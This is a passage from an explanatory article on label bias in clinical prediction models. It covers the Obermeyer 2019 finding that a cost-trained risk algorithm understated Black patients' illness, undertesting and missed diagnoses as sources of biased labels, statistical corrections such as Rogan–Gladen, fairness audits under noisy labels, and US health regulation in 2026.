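These results don't show which definition is closest to a physician's judgement. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries worked, but that is far too few to measure the accuracy of three labels. They cite earlier chart reviews in which the infection criteria of Sepsis-3 were more sensitive but less specific than the CDC's. Some patients counted as false alarms under the CDC's definition may therefore have had sepsis, and some counted as correct alarms under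 Sepsis-3 may not have had it.

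## Health spending as a label for illness

Model builders use the total cost of a patient's care as a proxy label for poor health because sicker people usually cost more. Unlike a sepsis label, spending isn't meant to mark a particular illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm trained on this label and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

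### The programme and the algorithm

The algorithm picked candidates for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and more closely coordinated treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use predictions to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

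The study took place at a large academic hospital, where the algorithm scored each patient once a year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor information from the records and claims and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

The algorithm's inputs were the patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, so the "risk score" was a prediction of that spending.

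Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, scores and training objective, along with data on the patients' later health. They studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data included 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

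### Accurate about cost and wrong about illness

The scores were well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but they were badly calibrated for health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
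| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Comparing predicted with actual spending in each group would have revealed almost no problem, even though Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients at the same threshold.

The two results are consistent because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than that of white patients with the same specific illnesses. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but only 12% higher costs. Less was spent on Black patients' inpatient surgery and outpatient specialist care, and more on their emergency visits and dialysis.

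A programme that selects patients by forecast spending can choose the wrong ones even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 ill patients, and in each group 100 have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to five. Care costs $2,000 a year per condition in group A and $1,600 in group B. A perfect cost model then forecasts $8,000 for a group A patient with four conditions and for a group B patient with five. If the programme accepts everyone with a forecast of at least $8,000, it takes 200 patients from group A and 100 from group B. If it gave the same 300 places to the patients with the most conditions, it would take 150 from each group.

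Leaving group membership out of the inputs would not help, because the forecast would still reflect the spending gap in past bills. The same is true when a diagnosis code is less sensitive in one group: removing group membership does not fix the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine from their data why spending differs. They point to research on barriers that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work and child care, and on Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

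### Three labels, trained alike

To test the label itself, the researchers trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and checked them on the remaining third. All three used the same method and excluded race. The first predicted total cost in the coming year, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

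| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which is fair for avoidable costs but understates the differences in total spending and chronic conditions. The highest-risk group chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the group chosen by the model trained on spending, and about 40% more of the chronic conditions. For a hospital that wants to find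 sick people, this is another reason to change the label.

Factors other than the label also affected who reached the top group. The commercial algorithm, trained on national data, and the model trained on the hospital's own data both predicted total cost, but 17.7% of the patients the commercial algorithm placed above the same percentile were Black, compared with 14.1% for the other model.

### What the 46.5% figure means

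The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. The simulation repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Of the roughly 3,000 patient-years above the threshold, the number belonging to Black patients would rise from about 530 to about 1,400.

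The simulation's 46.5% is far above the 26.7% reached by the model trained on chronic conditions, for two reasons. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its predictions. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, so a very sick white patient who scored just below the threshold never gained a place. The 46.5% is best read as a measure of the health gap at the threshold. The label experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from retraining.

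### Checking the health measure

The count of chronic conditions came from diagnosis codes, so the study used one proxy to test another. The count could understate or overstate how ill Black patients were compared with white patients. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year versus 4.94), which gave doctors fewer chances to record an illness. But they had more emergency visits (0.35 versus 0.19) and hospital stays (0.13 versus 0.09), which also produce codes.

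Laboratory values and blood pressure readings provide a check that does not depend on a coder. The researchers found that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse values on all five measures they compared: blood pressure, glycated haemoglobin for diabetes, LDL cholesterol, creatinine for kidney function, and haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) for anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher and their glycated haemoglobin 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies suggest that differences of this size are associated with death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

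Glycated haemoglobin is the weakest of these checks because its relation to blood sugar may differ between the groups, as in UK Biobank. Blood pressure does not have this problem. Only patients who were tested have measurements, and doctors may test the two groups at different rates. The programme could also have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores and so distorted the comparison, but the researchers ruled out a large effect in several analyses. Coding habits are unlikely to have produced the gap, because five different measures show a gap in the same direction as the codes.

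### The best label depends on who would benefit

A hospital with limited places in a programme wants to know how much each patient would gain from joining. Health records cannot provide this label, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a place. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most, and predict need instead.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that total cost was a reasonable choice if the aim was to save money, which is partly why programmes like this one exist, and if the most expensive patients could offer the largest savings. But they cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden crises that lead to emergency care, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home.

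Suppose one patient will need $90,000 of dialysis next year whatever anyone does, and another will cost $15,000, mostly for emergency visits that regular phone calls from a nurse could prevent. A total-cost label ranks the dialysis patient first, while an avoidable-cost label ranks the other patient first. A label that counts conditions can also mislead, because someone with five well-controlled illnesses may benefit less from a nurse's help than someone with two uncontrolled ones.

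The study therefore shows that total cost understates Black patients' illness, regardless of which label is best. It does not settle whether 21.0% or 26.7% is closer to the right share, and neither label directly measures benefit. A hospital could measure benefit by allocating some places at random and seeing who improved.

### Objections and replies

The algorithm was only a screening tool, and doctors could in principle have corrected its choices. The researchers looked at the 1.3% of patient-years in which patients actually enrolled, and compared them with simulated alternatives:

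| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients at each score, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health at each score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

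Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Doctors may not have corrected even that much, because the test found no significant difference between the 19.2% and the 18.3% (P = 0.83). The comparison is imperfect because real enrolment also depended on factors the simulation left out, such as which practice a patient attended. Even so, the patients doctors enrolled had, in total, less than half as much chronic illness as the patients a model trained on health would have chosen.

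White patients in the study outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* raised this imbalance, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist then at the University of Toronto who had no part in the study, replied that the ratio reflects the data that exist. The sample included more than 6,000 Black patients, which was enough to measure the gap. A more serious limit was that every patient came from one hospital system.

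A hospital that cannot replace the cost label can still try removing inputs, which improved the cost-trained model in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. By contrast, Obermeyer and colleagues write that fixing label bias requires new labels and no change to how developers fit models.

### The manufacturer's response and later audits

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which they did not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. This largely answers the objection that the original finding came from a single hospital.

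The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that improvement was predictable, because the new label included health and the test measured health. In October 2019 the researchers were planning an unpaid collaboration with the company to build better health measures into a later version.

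Eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Three years earlier, the society had published a comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms, based on how well they predicted cost.

In the same article, Obermeyer hoped that developers would run basic audits before a product reached a patient. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* gives reviewers a checklist that starts with whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, using the cost algorithm as the example. The checklist's developers tried it on models of hospital readmission.

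Other audits still test a cost model only against cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients* describes models for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The bias check on the cost predictions compared predicted with observed monthly costs in each racial and ethnic group. This is the right test for an insurer setting next year's budget. If the insurer used the forecasts to decide who needs help, the test would miss the kind of bias found in 2019, because the algorithm with that bias would have passed it.

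Auditors can also compare possible labels before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* re-examined the three labels from the 2019 experiment with a tool called AEquity, which measures how readily a model learns an outcome for each group of patients. The researchers report that 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, are enough to identify which label reduces the bias most, though they make up only 3% of the available data. But the tool can only compare the labels that researchers supply, and all three depend on the care patients received.

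Most of today's tools are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many still predict cost. Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since 2019 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from KFF, the health policy research organisation.

### US rules at the end of 2026

The federal rule closest to the problem comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its rules under that section to "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that these include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources. The definition also covers tools that determine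 eligibility for certain care, and even paper flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. It appears to cover an algorithm that chooses patients for care management.

The regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty to identify tools is poorly suited to finding label bias because it covers a model's inputs but not what the model predicts. The 2019 algorithm did not use race, so a search for race among the inputs would have missed it. The hospital would still have had to identify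 the algorithm because it used age and sex, but not because it used spending as a label.

This part of the 2024 rule is still in force. A federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in October 2025. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected sections, which do not include the one on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any federally funded programme, now offers less protection. In July 2026 HHS removed liability for "disparate impact" from its Title VI regulations. This liability applied to practices that harm one group more than another, even without any intent to discriminate. The deleted provisions included a ban on criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate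 Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as one piece of evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination. Individuals already could not sue over disparate impact, because the Supreme Court had ruled that out in 2001, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

Label bias of the kind found in 2019 can arise without intent to discriminate. The developer in that case excluded race and chose a label that most of the industry used. Without evidence of intent, HHS can no longer treat such bias as a violation of Title VI.

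It is less clear whether Section 1557 still covers unintended effects on racial groups. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that later civil rights laws, including Section 1557, also adopted a disparate impact standard. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the narrower reading of Title VI applies to Section 1557 too.

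Hospitals will also have less information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool supplied with it. These include the data the tool learned from, its known risks and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A careful buyer could use these facts to notice that a "risk score" predicted spending. In a February 2026 letter about the proposal to drop the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the facts to a nutrition label.

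HHS finalised the change in October and also dropped the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks. Its rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027. In total, the rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings in compliance costs at $1.55 billion.

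Hospitals can still demand the same details by contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers model contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, with a lighter version for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask each vendor which recorded quantity its model predicts and compare the model's scores with its own patients' blood pressure and laboratory results, as the 2019 study did.

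## Unequal testing and diagnosis

A group of patients that gets less care can have fewer tests as well as lower bills, so fewer of its illnesses are recorded. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how this affects a model trained on the test results.

### How a missing test becomes a low score

Clinicians decide whom to test mostly by symptoms, but cost, habit and bias can also play a part. Researchers then build a label from the results and mark every untested patient as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the few people who get tested. If one group is tested less, the model learns that patients like them seldom have the illness and gives them low scores. If clinicians use the scores to choose whom to test, that group gets even fewer tests, and the next model trains on even fewer recorded cases.

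Whether the gap grows depends on how a hospital uses the scores. In the earlier example of two groups of 5,000, each with a true risk of 10%, suppose doctors test a random 70% of group A and 50% of group B with a test that is always right. A model that can tell the groups apart then predicts risks of 7% and 5%. If the hospital divides the next year's 6,000 tests in proportion to those risks, each group gets as many tests as before and the gap stays the same. If it tests only patients with a score of at least 6%, nobody in group B gets a test, and the next model predicts a risk of zero for them.

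Chang and colleagues describe this feedback loop but did not simulate it. Their experiments cover a single round of training.

### Different testing rates and undertesting

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the share of patients tested. "Undertesting" is a difference between patients at the same risk. With P(test | *r*) for the share of patients at risk *r* who get the test, group B is undertested relative to group A if

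∫ max(0, P_A(test | *r*) − P_B(test | *r*)) d*r* > 0

In words, there are levels of risk at which doctors test group B less often than group A. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 patients in group A are at high risk, compared with 2,000 of the 5,000 in group B:

| | High-risk patients tested | Low-risk patients tested | All patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 32% |
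| Group B, same standard | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Group B, stricter standard | 50% | 20% | 32% |

The fair standard would fail an audit of overall testing rates because the groups' rates differ, while the stricter one would pass even though it leaves 600 more high-risk patients in group B untested. Undertesting distorts the labels only if some of the untested patients are ill.

### When unequal testing harms one group more

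Chang and colleagues study when missed cases make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. Their first measure is the difference between the groups' AUROCs. Their second compares the probability that the model ranks an ill patient from group A above a well patient from group B with the probability that it ranks an ill patient from group B above a well patient from group A.

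If two groups have the same mix of features, and patients with the same features have the same risk in either group, the model predicts the same average risk for both, even when doctors undertest one of them. The features don't distinguish the groups, so the missing cases lower everyone's score equally. With the 70% and 50% testing rates above, the model would predict 6% for everybody. Chang and colleagues think groups are unlikely to match this closely in practice, because features such as past illnesses and use of health care usually differ between them.

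Now let the mix of features differ, while the same features still mean the same risk. Here it matters which group doctors undertest. Suppose group B is sicker, and doctors test all the ill patients in one group and none in the other:

| Ill patients | Group A | Group B | Positive label if doctors test only A | Positive label if doctors test only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80 | 40 | 67% | 33% |
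| Moderately ill | 40 | 80 | 33% | 67% |

If doctors undertest the sicker group, the labels make moderate illness look less risky than mild illness, and the model learns the wrong order. If they undertest the healthier group, the labels miss many cases but keep the order correct. Chang and colleagues prove that in this second case the gap shrinks to zero as the training data grow, assuming that doctors test everyone above some level of risk and that the features perfectly separate ill patients from well ones.

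The same features can also indicate different risks in different groups. For example, the symptoms that best indicate heart disease may differ between women and men. If doctors weigh symptoms appropriately for each group but are stricter about diagnosing one of them, there may be no gap. But if they look for men's typical symptoms in everyone, they miss women in a pattern that does not match the women's risk, and the model learns that pattern.

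The researchers tested this on simulated patients with ten features. In one experiment, doctors tested every ill patient in a low-risk group and applied an increasingly strict threshold for testing to a high-risk group. The researchers trained models on 2,000 patients and scored the predictions against the true condition of 20,000 others.

| Ill high-risk patients missed | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group | Gap in cross-group ranking |
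|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.039 |
| 14.5% | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.045 |
| 46.2% | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.092 |
| 68.3% | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.166 |

The gap between the AUROCs rose from 0.007 to 0.050, but the model ranked patients worse in the group that doctors had tested fully. This is probably because most ill patients in the low-risk group are only just ill, and the model had learned from untested high-risk patients that similar people are well. Missed tests in one group can therefore harm another. When the researchers applied the strictest threshold to the low-risk group instead, the gaps were only 0.010 and 0.057.

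Another experiment varied which features signalled the illness in one group. The table shows the resulting gap in AUROC:

| | Doctors test every ill patient | Doctors test one group very sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Same signs of illness in both groups | 0.002 | 0.143 |
| Very different signs | 0.164 | 0.277 |

Much of the gap in the bottom row does not come from testing, since it appears even when doctors miss nobody. The 0.143 is more surprising, because the theory predicts no gap when the signs are the same. But the theory assumes unlimited data, and the 2,000 patients probably included too few recorded cases from the neglected group. A team with a modest dataset therefore can't rely on the theorems' predictions of no gap.

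### Testing rates in American hospitals

Chang and colleagues looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that researchers often use to train models. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests significantly more often in admissions of White patients than of Black patients. They ordered a basic metabolic panel in 71.3% of White patients' admissions and 63.7% of Black patients', and a blood culture in 15.2% and 13.0%. These rates do not prove undertesting, because they are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

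A later study by the same group, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), came closer to comparing patients at equal risk. It matched Black and White patients in the emergency departments of the Boston hospital and the University of Michigan exactly on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score a nurse assigns on arrival. Matching removed most of the difference in testing. For complete blood counts in Boston, the gap fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients in the unmatched data were typically nine years older, which explains part of the original gap.

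| Test (matched patients, Boston) | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan differences were almost the same size and in the same directions, including the higher rate of troponin tests among Black patients. Even small differences can affect labels. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture, and Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched White patients. If infection was equally common in both groups, a Sepsis-3 label could miss a larger share of cases among Black patients.

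But the study can't show whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much. The urgency score may be biased, although leaving it out of the matching gave similar results. Only about half of Black patients' visits in Boston had a match, so the findings may not hold for the unmatched visits.

### Dementia codes in Medicare

A missed diagnosis has the same effect on a label as a missed test. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for dementia in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*. They linked Medicare claims from 2016 to 2018 to the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that tests older Americans' memory and thinking whether or not a doctor has noticed a problem. The sample had 7,901 people aged 65 and over, about 12% of whom had dementia according to the survey.

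A definition requiring at least one code for likely dementia had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%. Adding weaker codes and dementia drugs raised the sensitivity to 58% (59% in the paper's text) and lowered the specificity to 93%.

The sensitivity of dementia codes ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in a group of southern states that includes Kentucky and Alabama. With samples of this size, the variation fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). If those figures are right, and 12% of older people in both regions have dementia, counting codes with 97% specificity would give a prevalence of 7.0% in the Pacific states and 9.8% in the southern ones.

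The published percentages also imply the code's sensitivity for different kinds of people with dementia:

| Characteristic | Sensitivity with it | Sensitivity without it |
|---|---|---|
| Education beyond high school | 57% | 48% |
| Medicaid as well as Medicare | 58% | 47% |
| Difficulty with a basic daily activity | 60% | 38% |
| Diabetes | 44% | 52% |
| High blood pressure | 47% | 57% |
| Male sex | 44% | 53% |

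The paper's text says women were more likely to be missed, but its table shows the opposite. Among people with dementia, the chance of being missed did not clearly differ by race or ethnicity, although several earlier studies had found that claims miss more cases in Black and Hispanic people. Among people without dementia, Hispanic people were more likely to have a dementia code.

Uneven diagnosis can make a real risk factor look weaker, as the diabetes figures show. In the survey, 14.1% of people with diabetes had dementia, compared with 11.1% of people without diabetes. In the codes, the figures were 9.4% and 8.4%. A model trained on the codes would therefore underestimate how much more common dementia is among people with diabetes.

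The survey is an imperfect reference standard because it does not diagnose dementia. Gianattasio and colleagues instead estimated each person's probability of having it, using an algorithm developed from 856 people who had a full assessment. The algorithm tends to count too many cases, so the code's true sensitivity is probably higher than 50%. The algorithm's developers tuned it to work equally well across racial groups but not across levels of education. People with less schooling may score worse on memory tests without having dementia, which could account for some of the education gap.

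*An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* used chart review instead. It reports a sensitivity of 60.0% for a rule based on codes and drugs, and no demographic differences. But the study had only 45 patients with impairment, and its reviewers could not find impairment that no clinician had noticed.

The direction of the bias also varies, as Jeong and colleagues found for anaemia, so a correction that assumes disadvantaged groups are always underdiagnosed could make a model worse.

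### Methods that model who gets tested

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) point out in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* that, judging from the records alone, all of the untested patients could be ill, or none of them. Training only on tested patients avoids labeling untested patients who are ill as healthy, but it works only if tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk. Researchers have proposed several ways to use data from all patients, and each depends on an assumption about how doctors choose whom to test.

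**Filling in the missing results.** Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, assume that a patient's group affects the chance of a test but not the chance of illness, once the other features are known. Their method, based on an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, works as follows:

1. Train a model of illness on the tested patients.
2. Train another model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test from their features and group.
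3. Label each tested patient with the real result and each untested patient with the illness model's estimate.
4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, pushing down the estimates for untested patients, most of all for those whom doctors would usually test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Estimates fall least for the kinds of patients who are common in the neglected group, which offsets the bias. The method can't learn about patients whom doctors never test.

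In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. A simpler model trained only on tested patients had the highest median AUROC, at 0.815, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative. But the tested-only model's AUROC fell to 0.623 in its worst simulation, while the new method's never fell below 0.768. The tested-only model was good enough when doctors tested most patients, but every method left a large gap between the groups when they tested very few.

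Chang and Wiens also ran a test on real records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They hid some of the sepsis labels according to invented testing policies. The method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels, and the next best method reached 0.593. Three of the other methods produced a smaller gap between Black and White patients, but one of them ranked patients worse than guessing. The features were weak predictors even with full labels, so this test could do little to separate good methods from bad ones.

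**Adding outside knowledge.** A doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell, which the record may not mention. Balachandar and colleagues allow for this by giving each patient an unrecorded component *Z* that affects both illness and testing:

risk score *r* = effect of recorded features + *Z*

chance of a test = σ(α × *r* + other effects of recorded features)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and α measures how strongly testing follows risk. Many combinations of values would fit the records about equally well, so the researchers add two constraints. The overall prevalence of the illness must match a known figure, and certain features must affect testing only through risk. For example, a patient's height should affect the chance of a cancer test only by changing the risk of cancer.

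The researchers applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies that about 1% of the untested women had cancer.

Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who returned for a later visit, the rates based on diagnoses at that visit were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups. Such checks on people whom doctors had not tested are rare, though the women who returned may differ from those who did not.

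Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts other evidence. Routine screening in Britain starts at about 50, so women who have a mammogram earlier tend to be at unusually high risk. The constraint corrected the age pattern, but its accuracy depends on the outside prevalence figure. National cancer statistics count only diagnosed cases, and UK Biobank's participants are healthier than the population those statistics describe.

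If doctors usually find an illness later in one group than in others, they have probably been testing that group less. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. They use a hidden Markov model, in which each patient moves through unseen stages (no disease, early disease, late disease) and occasional tests reveal the current one. They assume that tests are always right, that patients never improve, that early disease progresses at the same speed in everyone, and that doctors are equally likely to find late disease in every group. They use the fitted model to estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group, then train a prediction model on those estimates.

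In simulations that met the assumptions, an ordinary model predicted too few cases in the undertested group, with 1.34 actual cases for each predicted one. The correction brought this ratio to 1.01. When the simulated tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the corrected model's ratio was 1.20, still better than the ordinary model's 1.33. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the corrected model predicted slightly too many cases, with a ratio of 0.90, because the correction treated some of the faster progression as late diagnosis.

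The researchers then predicted chronic kidney disease over five years in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. In the fitted model, people with no disease or early disease had about a 2.5% chance of a urine test in any six months. The odds of a test were about ten times as high for people with diabetes and 2.8 times as high for people with high blood pressure. The odds were 31% lower for women than for men, and higher for non-White people and those in the most deprived areas.

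For people without diabetes, the ordinary model's ratio of actual to predicted cases was 1.55, with or without ethnicity, sex and deprivation. The corrected model's ratio was 1.01. But the "actual" cases in this comparison include diagnoses that the hidden Markov model filled in, so the corrected model was tested against the assumptions used to train it. Kidney tests on a random sample of participants without a diagnosis would show whether the filled-in cases are real.

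## Using a small reviewed sample to correct estimates and models

A chart review that measures a code's sensitivity and specificity also gives researchers what they need to correct a count based on that code. The formula that links a patient's chance of having the code to the chance of being ill also holds for a whole cohort. Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

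true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented cohort, 6.9% of patients have the code. The correction gives 0.059 ÷ 0.59, or 10%, which is the true rate.

### Correcting each group separately

The correction works for a group only if it uses that group's own error rates. In the two invented groups of 5,000, 10% of patients are ill, but the code's sensitivity is 70% in group A and 50% in group B.

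| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the code | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0 points |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 10.0% | 10.0% | none |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity of 60% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.4 points |

The pooled figure is the right average for the cohort, but it makes the false difference between the groups larger than it was in the raw codes. A team could review charts carefully and still publish this result in good faith if it reported only one overall sensitivity.

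Errors in the review also carry over into the corrected rate. If reviewers estimated group B's sensitivity at 40%, the corrected rate would be 12.6%, and at 60% it would be 8.3%. For rare illnesses, errors in specificity matter more. When 1% of patients are ill, the invented code marks 1.59% of them. With the true specificity of 99%, the formula returns 1%, but with an estimate of 98% it returns −0.7%, and a rate can't be negative.

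### Wrong labels in a fairness audit

A fairness audit compares a model's accuracy between groups, usually against the same kind of label that the model learned from, so it can show gaps that don't exist. Suppose half of a model's alerts are correct in both groups, and within each group the code's errors are as common among flagged patients as among everyone else. An auditor who checked the alerts against the code would find 35.5% correct in group A and 25.5% in group B. If the developer then raised group B's alert threshold until the two figures matched, ill patients in group B, which doctors already underdiagnose, would lose alerts.

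An audit can also miss a real gap. This happens when the patients whom the code misses are the ones whom the model misses too, for example because their symptoms are unusual (the table leaves out well patients who have the code):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the code | 350 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 280 | 200 |
| Ill patients without the code | 150 | 250 |
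| Of these, flagged by the model | 45 | 75 |
| Model's sensitivity, measured against the code | 80% | 80% |
| Model's true sensitivity | 65% | 55% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct this audit, because the code and the model make errors on the same people. Without reviewed charts, an auditor can only set upper and lower limits on the model's error rates. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for criminal justice, where some people reoffend without being arrested. The widest limits usually come from assuming that all these hidden cases have the highest scores, or that all have the lowest. In the example, the model's sensitivity depends on how many uncoded patients it flags, and could be anywhere from 56% to 86% in group A and from 40% to 90% in group B, which has 250 uncoded patients. The extremes are unlikely, but an auditor cannot rule them out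 from the records alone.

Some methods look for signs of label bias without checked labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests such methods on models that outline objects in images. They can detect which group has more label errors and in which direction, if the errors look different from the real signal in the image. The paper treats the results as indicators of possible bias, not as estimates of the error rate, and uses a small set of clean labels to confirm bias directly.

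### How many charts each group needs

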